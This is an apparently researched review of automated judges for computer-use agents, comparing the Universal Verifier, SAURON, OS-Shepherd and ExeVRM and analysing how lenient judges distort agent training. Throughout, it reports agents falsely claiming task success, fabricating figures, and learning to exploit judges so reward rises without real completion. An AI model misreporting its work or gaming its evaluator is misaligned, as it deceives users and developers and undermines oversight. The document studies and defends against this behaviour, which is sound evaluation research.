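*The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, by researchers at Microsoft and the browser company Browserbase, describes a judge called the Universal Verifier. Unlike WebJudge, it reads the agent's final answer, and it scores the run both without and with the screenshots. The main steps are:

1. A model writes a rubric from the task alone. For a task to find the best men's face wash according to *GQ* or *Men's Health* and buy it on Amazon, the criteria were to identify the product, find it on Amazon, and take the purchase as far as the agent had permission to go.
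2. The model scores each criterion from the agent's text and actions, without any screenshots.
3. A model rates every screenshot against every criterion. The verifier keeps the few most relevant ones for each criterion, such as the top five.
4. A model extracts the evidence in those screenshots and checks whether the rubric's assumptions hold. For example, a product that the rubric takes for granted may be out of stock.
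5. The model scores the rubric again with this evidence. Where a screenshot and the agent's account differ, the screenshot takes precedence.
6. Further steps look for side effects, such as an item in the cart that the user never requested, and decide whether the agent achieved the user's goal.

The verifier scores the agent's text first without the screenshots and then with them, to expose unsupported claims. The developers found that a model that can see the screenshots may use them to find support for something the agent said without any basis. The first pass records the score the agent's account would get by itself. If the score changes in the second pass, the verifier examines the difference.

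In one run, the agent had to report how well an image-captioning model performed. It said the model improved a standard score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave the figure as 2.8%, and the verifier caught the contradiction. A judge that only checked whether the agent had opened the right paper and reported a number would have passed the run.

Rubrics can also make a judge too strict. An early version of the verifier scored a run in which the agent had to find a concert on Eventbrite and look up the performers' songs on Spotify. The rubric included points for ticket prices and web links that the user had not requested, and the run failed with 5 points out of 9. Under a revised rubric without those criteria, the run scored 5 out of 6 and passed. The developers also found that when a model wrote the rubric and scored the run in one request, it would tailor the criteria to what the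 agent had done, much as Andrade and colleagues found with their descriptions of success.

The verifier gives each run two results. The *process score* is the number of points earned divided by the maximum available, counting only the criteria that apply:

process score = points earned / points available.

The *outcome* is either a success or a failure from the user's point of view. An agent that chooses the right product, is stopped by a login wall, and reports the problem honestly can earn a full process score, but the outcome is a failure because the user has nothing in the cart. Scoring process and outcome separately lets the judge credit good work without declaring the task complete.

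### What the human labels show

To test the verifier, its developers built *CUAVerifierBench*, a set of 246 runs by Fara-7B, a small computer-use agent. Microsoft's annotators labelled the 140 runs in the internal set, and annotators hired through Browserbase labelled the other 106, which came from Online-Mind2Web.

The benchmark reports agreement as *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by chance:

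κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Here p_o is the share of runs on which the two labellers agree, and p_e is the share expected if each gave the same number of passes at random. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On the Browserbase runs, the Universal Verifier agreed with the labels 88% of the time, but its κ was only 0.58 because most of the runs had failed, so chance would have produced agreement on about 71%.

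The table gives the outcome results.

| Judge and model | Internal: failures passed | Internal: successes rejected | Internal: κ | Browserbase: failures passed | Browserbase: successes rejected | Browserbase: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 60% | 12% | 0.13 |
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 0.43 | 28% | 18% | 0.36 |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 0.44 | 40% | 12% | 0.26 |
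| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 0.33 | 26% | 29% | 0.31 |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 0.64 | 8% | 31% | 0.58 |

The paper's abstract gives false positive rates of at least 45% for the WebVoyager judge and at least 22% for WebJudge. Those figures are correct for the older models but not for GPT-5.2, which the Universal Verifier uses. When all three designs used GPT-5.2, the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge passed 7% to 28% of failures, and the Universal Verifier passed 1% to 8%. The Universal Verifier rejected about a third of the successes on both sets.

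The 1% false positive rate would probably be higher on other data, because it was measured on the internal set that the developers had used to refine the verifier over 32 rounds of experiments. The set is also small. The published rates suggest it has 59 failed runs, and a judge that made no errors on 59 failed runs could still have an actual false positive rate of up to about 5%.

The Browserbase labels have a different problem. The annotators first judged each run without seeing the verifier's output, then read its verdict and reasoning and could change their minds. The results in the table use the revised labels. Annotators changed 34 individual outcome judgments, 31 of them from success to failure, in agreement with the verifier. The published rates imply that the number of runs labeled successful fell from about 30 to 17.

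The annotators may have noticed real mistakes, or they may have deferred to the judge. One annotator's comments support the first explanation for at least some runs. The annotator had accepted a list of services at a UPS location because they sounded like normal UPS services, then rechecked the screenshots and found none of the services in them.

The verifier's false positive rate was low even before the revision, at 5% against the original labels. The other judges' rates might also have been lower on those labels, but they would still have been higher than the verifier's. Even if the judges had passed every run whose label changed from success to failure, the WebVoyager judge and WebJudge on GPT-5.2 would still have passed about 16% and 13% of the original failures.

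The evidence is weaker for the claim that the verifier agrees with people as well as they agree with each other. Its κ against the original labels was 0.39, while two annotators working without its output had a κ of 0.57. It also rejected 62% of the runs that the annotators had first called successful. The true figure depends on how many of the changed labels were corrections.

With o4-mini, WebJudge wrongly passed 40% of the failed runs here, compared with about 9% in its developers' own test, although the tasks came from the same benchmark. The agents differed, and some of the labels here had changed. The annotators here also counted a run as a failure if the agent found the information but never gave it to the user. A judge that isn't given the final response can't reliably detect that kind of failure. In one such run, the agent reached the right page of neighbourhood maps for Brooklyn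 but did not return the list.

The choice of judge can change an agent's reported success rate considerably. On 594 WebVoyager tasks, the benchmark's own judge gave Fara-7B a success rate of 74.6%, and the Universal Verifier gave it 37.9%. Some of the difference must come from the verifier rejecting good runs. If it made errors at the same rates as on the human-labelled sets, the true success rate would be about 50%. The paper also reports that the WebVoyager judge passed 60% of the failures in this comparison, but the Universal Verifier, not human labellers, decided which runs were failures.

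### Whether the claim check makes the difference

The Universal Verifier differs from the older judges in its rubric, its choice of screenshots, its two scoring passes and its separate outcome decision. No published test removes only the two-pass check. The developers attribute the gains to the combined design and, based on their development history, credit rubric design with roughly half of the improvement in κ.

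They also conclude that a judge's accuracy depends on its design and not on the model it uses. Their tests on the internal set support the claim about design but not the one about the model. With GPT-4o, the Universal Verifier passed 36% of failures and rejected 12% of successes, compared with 45% and 24% for the WebVoyager judge. With o4-mini, it passed 15% and rejected 25%, compared with 22% and 33% for WebJudge. The design reduced both kinds of error each time, whereas a judge that was merely stricter would not have rejected fewer successes. But changing the Universal Verifier's model from GPT-4o to GPT-5.2 lowered the share of failures it passed from 36% to zero in the same test, a much larger drop than the change in design produced.

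Another test gave o4-mini and GPT-4o the same rubrics, written by GPT-5.2, instead of having each model use its own. o4-mini then passed 4 of the 59 failed runs instead of 9, while GPT-4o passed 20 instead of 21. A better rubric therefore isn't enough if the model applying it accepts weak evidence.

*Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge called SAURON that enforces the check more directly. One model investigates the run and proposes claims, each with the location of its evidence. A separate component fetches the content from that location. If the claim is an exact value, the component mechanically compares it with the content. Otherwise, it passes only the claim and the content to a model, so the agent's account and the first model's reasoning can't influence the answer. SAURON accepts a verdict only if verified claims support it.

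In one example, the agent replied that it had updated a spending report. The report gave a total of $1,147 for Amazon, but the account data the agent had retrieved came to $1,832.48. SAURON compared the two values and marked the criterion as not met, without relying on the agent's claim.

To measure how well SAURON catches failures, Sanayei and colleagues made 637 pairs of runs, each with one clean version and one with an added fault. The faults included fabricated claims and mismatches between the agent's actions and the final state. SAURON flagged 97% of the faulty runs and 2% of the clean ones. Other judges did worse even when they received the full record, so having the evidence did not guarantee that they used it. Similarly, Mohammadi's judge read every step and still accepted an invented promise.

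SAURON's results come from personal-assistant tasks in a simulated environment, where a program can read a stored value exactly. A web judge that works from screenshots has to read the value from an image, and may misread it or never receive the relevant part of the page. The results are strong evidence for making a judge look up each claim, but they don't show how well this works on websites.

### When the screenshots don't show a claim

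A claim that the screenshots contradict, such as breakfast in the hotel example, is easy to handle. The booking itself is harder because the screenshots neither confirm it nor rule it out. Under the WebVoyager rule, the judge should believe the agent, but newer designs mostly do the opposite. The judge's prompt in *SmartSnap* (2025) forbids inferring any action or state that the evidence does not explicitly show, and SAURON marks every unresolved criterion as not met.

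The Universal Verifier's instructions depend on why the evidence is missing:

- If the agent states a price that appears in no screenshot, it has invented the price, and the run fails.
- If the agent must name the highest-ranked team in a hockey conference but looks at only one of its two divisions, it has skipped part of the work, and the run fails.
- If the agent reports that a business has no online booking, and none of the pages it visited has a booking option, the absence supports the report. The run can pass.

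The third case shows the problem with a blanket rule. *SmartSnap*'s judge must fail any agent that says it cannot find the information or that the task is impossible. This prevents agents from passing by giving up, but it also fails agents whose reports are true.

How much a missing screenshot should count against a claim depends on how likely the record was to show it. Let *p* be the share of such claims that are true and *a* the probability that the record shows evidence for a true one. Assume for simplicity that false claims leave no evidence either way. The probability that an unshown claim is true is then

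p(1 − a) / (p(1 − a) + 1 − p).

Suppose 80% of the claims are true. If the record shows 95% of the true claims, a claim it doesn't show has only about a 17% chance of being true, so the judge should reject it. If the record shows only half of them, that chance rises to about 67%, and rejecting the claim would usually be a mistake.

A booking normally leads to a confirmation page. If the judge has every screenshot after the click and none shows a confirmation, the claim is probably false, or the agent stopped before the result appeared. Breakfast might appear only in small print below the edge of the window, so its absence from the screenshots is weaker evidence against the claim. The strict rule therefore suits claims about actions better than claims about details, and it needs a nearly complete record. A developer can also improve the record by gathering new evidence after the run. *VeriCUA*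 (2026) does this with a verifier that probes the machine's state once the agent has stopped.

A judge that requires evidence for every claim will wrongly reject a larger share of successful runs as the number of claims grows. If it finds evidence for 95% of true claims, and its misses are independent, it will pass about 81% of successful runs with four claims and 66% of those with eight. This may help explain why strict judges reject so many successes. The Universal Verifier reduces the problem by separating serious failures from trivial ones, so an agent can still pass if it rounds $5.95 to $6 but not if it buys an unrequested warranty.

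### The cost in model calls

An ordinary judge needs one request per run. WebJudge needs one for the key points, one for each screenshot and one for the verdict, or 49 for a run with 47 screenshots. The Universal Verifier's developers report 65 requests for a run of that length with three criteria, including 47 to rate the screenshots and 10 to extract evidence. Repeating the last three steps for a majority vote would add more requests.

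Many of these requests can run at the same time. A smaller model that a developer can run locally, such as WebJudge-7B, can rate the screenshots, which leaves two requests to a large model for a run of any length. A developer can reuse the rubric for every attempt at a task, as with the description in Self-Grounded Verification, but each attempt's screenshots need new ratings.

The difference matters most in training. *WebGym* (Bai, Taymanov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that collects 1,800 runs in 30 minutes, averaging 13.2 steps each. If each step produces one screenshot, WebJudge would need about 27,000 requests to score those runs, while an ordinary judge would need 1,800.

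A judge that reads less of the record costs less but can be much less accurate. On 100 personal-assistant runs, SAURON cost about $298 with GPT-5.6 Sol, while a judge that read only the agent's response cost $76. Sanayei and colleagues found that SAURON identified unmet criteria with an F1 score of 0.96, compared with 0.65 for the cheaper judge.

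## Can a judge be trained to reject false claims of completion?

Checking claims one at a time can take dozens of model calls per run. A small model trained to read the run once and give a verdict needs less computation. Sun and colleagues released two such judges in July 2026, OS-Shepherd-9B and OS-Shepherd-35B, named for their size in billions of parameters. They trained both to be less lenient than the 27 judges in their OSReward benchmark, but still gave them the agent's reasoning and actions. ExeVRM, which came out four months earlier, never receives the agent's text.

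### Labels from judges that agree

The 1,019 labelled runs in OSReward took about 800 hours of human work, and Sun and colleagues needed roughly a hundred times as many examples for training, so they had other models do the labelling. Their benchmark had shown that no single judge was reliable enough for this. A majority vote of the top three judges was only about one point more accurate than the best judge alone, because strong judges tend to fail on the same runs. Unlike an evaluator, though, someone assembling a training set doesn't need a verdict on every run and can discard those on which the judges disagree.

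Sun and colleagues collected runs by agents built on Claude, Gemini, GPT, Kimi and Qwen models and added several public collections. Strong judges scored the runs using varying numbers of screenshots, producing 321,631 verdicts. The researchers kept a run only if the verdicts were nearly unanimous and none of the strongest judges disagreed. About 85% of runs met this standard. The resulting corpus, OS-Shepherd-100K, has about 96,600 examples for the main training stage, drawn from 70,000 runs. Of these examples, 59% are labeled "success".

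On the benchmark, removing the agent's text had changed verdicts far more than changing the screenshots, so every example keeps the full text and includes a written explanation of the verdict. Where possible, that explanation comes from Gemini 3.1 Pro, because mixing several models' writing styles had made early training unstable.

The filter can't remove a mistake that all the judges make. The published figures allow a rough estimate of how common such mistakes are. The top judges agree with each other at a κ of about 0.71. If two of them each pass about half the runs, they give the same verdict on 85.5% of runs and different verdicts on 14.5%. Suppose each is wrong on 12% of runs, as Gemini 3.1 Pro was. Whenever they disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so the share of runs on which both are wrong is

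(12% + 12% − 14.5%) / 2 ≈ 4.8%.

The two judges' errors coincide on more than the 1.4% of runs expected if the errors were independent, so about one in 18 of the labels they agree on would be wrong. A larger panel shares fewer mistakes, but every judge in the pool was wrong on 1% of the benchmark's runs. The strongest judges pass a failed run about twice as often as they reject a successful one, so most of the remaining wrong labels are probably failures marked as successes.

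### The two training stages

Sun and colleagues started from two sizes of Qwen3.5, an open-weight model. In the first stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce the explanation and verdict in each example.

The second stage uses reinforcement learning to target false successes, which the model had learned less well than other examples. Sun and colleagues looked for runs where the model's most likely verdict was wrong but some randomly sampled verdicts were right. They gathered about 3,100 runs, mostly false successes, and included some ordinary successes to protect recall.

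For each run, the model writes eight explanations with verdicts. An answer earns a reward *w* of 1 if its verdict matches the label, 0.1 if the verdict is wrong but the format is correct, and 0 if the format is wrong. The training method, GRPO, then compares each answer with the rest of its group. In its standard form, the advantage of answer *i* is

Aᵢ = (wᵢ − mean of the eight rewards) / standard deviation of the eight rewards.

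Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of the eight verdicts are right, each right one has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the run. A small penalty, weighted at 0.001, discourages the model from drifting far from its first-stage version.

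The labels in the second stage still come from the panel of judges. If a false success fooled the whole panel, its label is "success", and the model loses reward for rejecting it. This stage can therefore teach the model to catch false successes that the judges recognised, but not the ones they missed.

### What training changed

The table compares each judge with the model it started from, using the same error rates as the earlier OSReward table.

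| Judge | Failures passed, all runs | Successes rejected, all runs | Failures passed, hard subset | Successes rejected, hard subset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 40.1% | 1.1% | 85.9% | 2.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-9B | 14.0% | 13.4% | 42.4% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, untrained | 25.5% | 7.6% | 63.1% | 16.3% |
| OS-Shepherd-35B | 13.8% | 15.0% | 39.9% | 31.4% |

On the full set, the 9B model passed about 151 fewer failed runs after training and rejected about 54 more successful ones. Its precision rose from 65% to 82%, so it did more than reject runs at random. The 35B model improved less because it was less lenient before training, and the two trained judges performed almost equally well.

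The remaining false positives are nearly all in the hard subset. Outside that subset, the 9B model passed about 62 failed runs before training and almost none afterwards. The published rates are slightly inconsistent, since they imply 84 false positives in the hard subset but only 81 in the full set, which includes it. Even after training, both judges were less accurate on the hard subset (60.2% and 62.7%) than a judge that marks every run as a failure.

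Sun and colleagues plot how the 9B model changed after each stage but do not give its intermediate false positive rate or recall. They credit the first stage with most of the gain in accuracy. The second, they say, changed the kind of errors the model made more than the number, catching more failures but lowering recall. One likely reason is that most of the runs in the second stage were failures, so the model could earn more reward just by rejecting more runs. The second stage, though aimed at false successes, thus seems to have made the judge stricter without making it much better at telling false successes from real ones.

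### Other benchmarks and cost

Sun and colleagues also compared the judges with the handwritten tests of OSWorld, WebArena and AndroidWorld, a benchmark of phone tasks. The OS-Shepherd models agreed with the tests more often than any other open model on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, and did about as well as the leading commercial judges on WebArena. Most WebArena runs fail, and the untrained 9B model scored worse there than a judge that marks every run as a failure, but training corrected this.

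Successes are more common in the other two benchmarks. There, OS-Shepherd-9B caught far more failures than the general Qwen judges, including one about 44 times its size. But Sun and colleagues describe the overall effect as a shift towards strictness, with little change in the average of the share of successes accepted and the share of failures caught. The result was stronger on OSReward, where that average rose from 79.4% to 86.3% for the 9B model.

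Judging all 1,019 OSReward runs costs $1.36 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $45.44 with GPT-5.5 and $86.04 with Claude Opus 4.8. Sun and colleagues say OS-Shepherd-9B costs 30 to 60 times less than these two commercial judges. A reinforcement learning run of 200 updates, each with 16 attempts at each of 16 tasks, requires 51,200 verdicts. They estimate that these verdicts would cost about $68 with OS-Shepherd-9B, $2,300 with GPT-5.5 and $4,000 with Claude Opus 4.8.

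The two commercial judges are also more accurate, scoring 67.3% and 69.7% on the hard subset. Gemini 3 Flash is a closer match to OS-Shepherd-9B, at $2.02 for the full set. It is slightly more accurate overall (87.0% against 86.1%), but it accepts 20% of failed runs as successes, compared with 14% for OS-Shepherd-9B. The trained judge's main advantage over a cheap commercial one is therefore fewer false positives, though it also costs about a third less.

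### A judge that sees only the screen

In *Video-Based Reward Modeling for Computer-Use Agents*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present ExeVRM, a judge that receives the user's instruction and a video of the run. The video contains one screenshot per action, up to 100. The judge never receives the agent's reasoning, actions or closing message, so an agent can't mislead it by claiming success in any of them.

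A hundred detailed screenshots would overload a model of this size. ExeVRM therefore discards large patches of uniform background and parts of the screen that have barely changed since an earlier frame. This lets the model work at a higher resolution, where small text stays legible. The 8-billion-parameter version judged 84.7% of test runs correctly at the higher resolution and 81.5% at the lower one.

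The training set, ExeVR-53k, has about 53,000 examples from three sources. About 23,000 are attempts by 30 agents at OSWorld tasks. The benchmark's scripts passed 32% of these attempts. The other 30,000 come from AgentNet and ScaleCUA, two collections made up mostly of successful demonstrations. To get failures from these, Song and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a recording and had it write an instruction that suited the same screen but that the recording did not fulfil. They checked these pairs of instructions and recordings by hand.

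ExeVRM's test set contained 789 runs held out from the same data, about half of them successes. The 8B version was 84.7% accurate, compared with 80.3% for ByteDance's Seed-2.0 Pro and 75.0% for GPT-5.2. The false positive rates below are calculated from precision and recall. The last two columns cover the 189 runs in which agents attempted OSWorld tasks.

| Judge | Failures passed, all runs | Successes passed, all runs | Failures passed, OSWorld runs | Successes passed, OSWorld runs |
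|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untrained | 14% | 49.9% | 22% | 64.9% |
| ExeVRM-8B | 18% | 87.7% | 13% | 77.7% |
| Seed-2.0 Pro | 14% | 74.7% | 15% | 85.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 27% | 76.7% | 30% | 90.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B, the model from which Song and colleagues built ExeVRM, rejected half of the successes when it saw only the video. In OSReward, where it also read the agent's text, it accepted 99.8% of successes and 40% of failures. The runs and prompts also differed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the text. But it shows that the model isn't always lenient, and that training ExeVRM mostly had to correct excessive strictness.

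ExeVRM's advantage over commercial models disappears on the OSWorld runs, where its accuracy was 82.5% and Seed-2.0 Pro's was 85.1%. Song and colleagues note that their judge can mark a run as failed because of the agent's early failed attempts, even when the agent later succeeds.

ExeVRM also scored much higher than older judging prompts, including those of AER, the simplified judge and *ZeroGUI*, all running on untrained Qwen3-VL. However, the comparison probably didn't use identical labels. Accuracy, precision and recall together determine the share of runs in a test set that are labelled successful, and for the Mac and Windows runs, the published figures imply a share of about 75% for the older prompts and 50% for ExeVRM.

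ExeVRM isn't given the agent's closing message, so it can't detect when an agent finds the right page but gives the user the wrong number. It also can't recognize an honest report that a task is impossible, and Song and colleagues removed unsolvable tasks from their test. These gaps make it less useful for judging web agents than its accuracy on desktop and phone tasks suggests.

*SeekJudge* (2026) describes a design between the two. The page for its trained model, ZJUSCL's *SeekJudge-9B*, lists screenshots and actions as inputs, so such a judge could grade an answer if the agent delivers it as an action.

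### Does the judge inherit its labellers' deference?

OS-Shepherd was trained mostly on explanations from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which passed 13.8% of failures on OSReward. The two trained judges passed 14.0% and 13.8%. On the hard subset, Gemini passed 38.4%, slightly fewer than either trained judge. Training thus removed most of the leniency of the original Qwen models, but did not make the judges stricter towards failures than Gemini.

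Inheritance would produce this pattern, but two judges can have similar rates without passing the same runs. Sun and colleagues measured, run by run, how often the 27 untrained judges agreed with one another. Doing the same for OS-Shepherd and Gemini 3.1 Pro would show whether they make the same mistakes.

The three outside benchmarks offer more independent evidence, because their scripts check the state of a website or file rather than the agent's claims about it. On these benchmarks, OS-Shepherd caught many failures that untrained open models accepted as successes, so the labels clearly did not teach it to accept every claim. The results do not show how it handles false successes that the labelling judges had accepted, since Sun and colleagues do not report those separately.

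Human labels would avoid the problem but cost more. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2025) trained the model in *GUI-Shepherd* on 52,000 interactions with human-annotated scores, but it gives feedback on individual steps. ExeVRM's labels come from scripts, demonstrations and the mismatched instructions that people checked, so it doesn't learn from another judge's verdicts on agents' claims either.

### Does it learn the agents' phrasing?

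A trained judge might recognise how a particular agent writes when it fails, and reject the run without checking the page. Such a judge would do well in tests until it met an unfamiliar agent.

OSReward can't rule this out, because all four model families behind its agents also appear in OS-Shepherd's training data. Sun and colleagues compared the training instructions with the benchmark's and found no close matches, but this only shows that the tasks were new to the judge. The outside benchmarks also partly overlap with the training data. Some training runs used the same websites as WebArena, and the phone runs came from a collection built around AndroidWorld.

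The phone data pairs a strong agent, Gemini 3.1 Pro, with a much weaker one, Qwen2.5-VL, to produce both successes and failures. If the weaker agent fails more often, a judge could also learn a shortcut, getting many labels right just by recognising which agent wrote the text. This pairing supplied about 1,000 of the false successes for the second training stage. That stage left the image-processing part of the model unchanged, so any improvement had to come from how the model used the images and text.

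Sun and colleagues reran untrained judges without the agent's reasoning but report no such test for OS-Shepherd, so it is unknown whether training made that judge rely more on the page or only made it less likely to accept what the agent writes. Testing OS-Shepherd on an agent family absent from its training data would help settle this, as would repeating the altered-reasoning test from *Gaming the Judge*.

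ExeVRM could learn an agent's visible habits, such as how the agent moves between windows, but it can't learn the agent's phrasing. Song and colleagues used 30 agents to reduce this risk. Their demonstrations may contain a different shortcut, because GPT-5.2 wrote the instructions for the artificial failures. A model trained on these pairs could learn to recognise GPT-5.2's style of instruction, which would give it an advantage over untrained models on test runs made the same way. This could partly explain why ExeVRM leads on the demonstrations but not on the OSWorld runs.

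The OSWorld runs don't have that problem, and training improved the verdicts on both failed and successful runs. The untrained model passed 21 of the 95 failed runs and 61 of the 94 successful ones, while ExeVRM-8B passed 12 and 73. But the runs cover only ten tasks, and the agents came from the same pool as in training. The training data has about 64 attempts per OSWorld task, and Song and colleagues do not say whether they excluded the other attempts at those ten tasks from it.

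## What does this deference do to the reward an agent is trained on?

Developers can use a judge's verdicts to train an agent in two ways. In *filtered imitation*, they collect the agent's runs, keep those the judge passes and train the agent to copy them. In reinforcement learning, each verdict becomes a reward. When the judge passes a failed run that the agent reported as a success, filtered imitation trains the agent to copy that run, and reinforcement learning rewards the agent for it.

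### What the judge lets into a training set

In the notation used earlier, a judge's precision is R·s / (R·s + F·(1 − s)). It is also the share of good examples in a filtered training set. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 attempts and succeeds on 30% of them.

| Judge | Recall | False positive rate | Successes kept | Failures kept | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 80% | 20% | 240 | 140 | 63% |
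| Very lenient | 80% | 45% | 240 | 315 | 43% |
| Strict | 65% | 5% | 195 | 35 | 85% |

The strict judge rejects 45 more successful runs and 105 more failed runs than the lenient one. The developer can replace the lost successes by collecting about 230 more attempts, which would add only about eight failures to the accepted runs. The replacements may come from easier tasks, though, because strict judges tend to reject runs with many details to confirm.

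Deference also lets the agent raise the judge's false positive rate, which these fixed rates don't show. Suppose a judge passes 45% of failed runs in which the agent claims success and no other failed runs. If the agent claims success in 44% of its failed runs, the judge's overall false positive rate is 20%, as in the first row. If the agent learns to claim success every time, the rate rises to 45%, as in the second row. The share of runs that pass then rises from 38% to about 56%, so a developer watching the reward would think the agent was improving, even though it completes no more tasks than before and the judge has not changed.

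### A worked example with group-relative rewards

Sun and colleagues trained their judges with group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which can also train agents. Each group then consists of several attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a positive or negative advantage, calculated from the rewards as before.

In a hypothetical set of eight attempts, the agent succeeds in two, fails but claims success in three, and fails and admits it in three. A pass earns a reward of 1 and a fail earns 0.

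| Attempts | Accurate judge | Judge that accepts every claim | Judge that passes three failures at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two successes | +1.73 | +0.77 | +0.77 |
| Three failures with a false claim | −0.58 | +0.77 | −0.26 on average |
| Three admitted failures | −0.58 | −1.29 | −0.26 on average |

The last two judges each pass three failed attempts, so they have the same precision and false positive rate. The judge with random errors weakens the training signal, but it still rewards successes more than failures on average, and it treats failures the same whether the agent claims success or admits failure. The judge that accepts every claim of success rewards a false claim as much as a real success and penalises an admission of failure more than twice as heavily as an accurate judge would.

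A judge that accepts only some false claims still has this effect. If it rejects two of the three, a false claim has an average advantage of −0.09, compared with −0.77 for an admission of failure. The difference is (F₁ − F₀) / σ, where F₁ and F₀ are the judge's false positive rates on failures with and without a false claim, and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The incentive to make false claims therefore depends on the gap between the two rates, which can't be calculated from a single false positive rate.

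Deference does the most damage on tasks the agent cannot do at all. If four of eight attempts claim success and four admit failure, an accurate judge fails all eight and the agent learns nothing from the task. A judge that accepts claims gives the first group +1 and the second −1, so the agent can learn only to claim success. Yang and colleagues drop any task whose attempts all pass or all fail. That filter would remove the impossible task if the judge were accurate, but with a judge that accepts claims, the task would stay in training until every attempt claimed success.

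They also give every step of an attempt the same advantage. Training would therefore reinforce a false claim of success along with the clicks that came before it, and would discourage any useful steps that came before an honest admission of failure.

The example assumes that the two kinds of failure are otherwise alike. In practice, an agent that admits failure may have given up too early, and penalising it could teach it to persist. Only training an agent can show which effect is larger.

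### Agents trained on different judges

Yang and colleagues trained separate agents on the rewards from different versions of their judge, then tested them on the OSWorld tasks for Chrome, the email program Thunderbird and the VLC media player. As before, the error counts below are the smallest that fit the published precision and recall.

| Judge | Precision | Failures passed (calculated) | Successes rejected (calculated) | Trained agent's success rate |
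|---|---|---|---|---|
| All screenshots and the agent's responses | 44.3% | 44 | 12 | 24.0% |
| All screenshots | 53.7% | 25 | 18 | 25.6% |
| All screenshots, several votes | 61.5% | 15 | 23 | 27.2% |

The first two rows come closest to isolating the effect of deference on training, because their judges differ only in whether they read the agent's text. Hiding the text raised the agent's success rate by 1.6 points. This is weak evidence because each version has only one reported score, with no measure of spread. When the same researchers repeatedly tested an agent on all 369 OSWorld tasks, its score had a standard deviation of about one point, and scores on a smaller set would normally vary more. The gain from voting is as large, but neither judge in that comparison read the agent's text, so it comes from a general reduction in false positives.

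Yang and colleagues conclude that false positives harm training more than false negatives do. They reason that an agent learns what to do from a positive reward but gets less guidance from a negative one. Their results fit this explanation, but the agent also did better as the judge's total errors fell, from 56 to 43 to 38 across the three judges. A fourth judge, which saw only the last screenshot, passed fewer failures than the one in the second row but rejected 28 successes. Yang and colleagues describe the success rate of the agent trained with it as low, which suggests that missed successes matter too.

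The GRPO formula gives a reason to expect false positives to be worse than false negatives when success is rare. If one of eight attempts succeeds and the judge misses it, all eight are scored as failures and the agent learns nothing from the task. If the judge instead passes one of the failures, that failure and the real success each get an advantage of +1.73. The reverse is true when seven of eight attempts succeed. Passing the one failure then leaves the agent nothing to learn from, while rejecting one of the successes gives it an advantage of −1.73. The main agent in these experiments, UI-TARS, solved only 17.7% of OSWorld tasks before training, so the finding may not hold for a much stronger agent.

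Training also seems to have made UI-TARS less likely to report that a task was impossible. Its success rate rose from 17.7% to 20.2% on all OSWorld tasks and from 11.3% to 15.8% on the feasible ones. These figures imply that its success rate on the 30 impossible tasks fell from about 90% to about 70%. Yang and colleagues suggest that false positives may have made the agent overconfident, and that the judge may have lacked the software knowledge to recognise an impossible task.

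The judge never read the agent's text, so deference to it cannot explain the drop. Hiding the text may have contributed, since the judge could not see the agent say that a task was impossible. The researchers had already added impossible tasks to the training set to reduce the problem. An agent trained without them recognised 22% of the impossible tasks in the three-application test, compared with 41% for one trained with them.

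An agent trained by filtered imitation, using only runs the judge passed, reached 24.5% when new runs were collected during training and 22.4% when all runs were collected at the start. Reinforcement learning reached 27.2%. This compares training methods, so it doesn't show how much the judge's errors lowered either method's score.

### Rising reward without success

In the worst case, an agent learns to get reward from the judge without doing the task. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) reports this outcome on the Assemble-Nut task, where a model set the reward based on images and the instruction. The reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The model received no closing message from the agent, so this result shows that an agent can exploit a judge's errors without claiming success, but it isn't evidence about deference to such claims.

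Tests of a judge on runs from before training may not cover the behaviour that training later produces. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, a system that addresses this by training its judge on runs from the current agent. The survey still lists keeping judges reliable under sustained training as an open problem.

Another approach is to give the judge a reference that the agent cannot influence. In *GSAR*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) do this for phone tasks by taking the last screenshot of a successful attempt, having a model mark the parts that matter, and showing the result to the judge. They report over 90% accuracy on a test set of more than 300 runs. The judge still reads the agent's action history, which they say often leads judges to pass failed runs when they have no such reference.

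Most of the references come from GPT-4o attempts that passed an automatic filter. If that filter accepts a false success, the reference will show the wrong final screen, and the judge may then reward every later attempt that reproduces it.

### Self-improvement without training

Andrade and colleagues argue that fine-tuning is likely to suffer when a judge passes many failed runs. They did not test this, but their error rates indicate the makeup of such a training set. From the 910 VisualWebArena runs, the ordinary Gemini 2.5 Flash judge would keep about 385 successes and 256 failures. With Self-Grounded Verification (SGV), which has the model describe how to do the task before it sees the run, the same judge would keep about 360 successes and 140 failures.

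They did test *Reflexion*, in which an agent writes notes about each attempt and reads them before the next one. The prompt for these notes includes the judge's verdict and a request for possible reasons why the agent did or did not achieve the objective. So when the judge passes a failed attempt, the agent has to explain why that attempt succeeded, and it reads this explanation before its next attempt.

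The agent's success rate rose by up to 21 points over three rounds when the benchmark's scripts supplied correct verdicts. It soon stopped improving with the ordinary judge, but rose by up to 10.4 points with SGV, about half the gain with correct verdicts.

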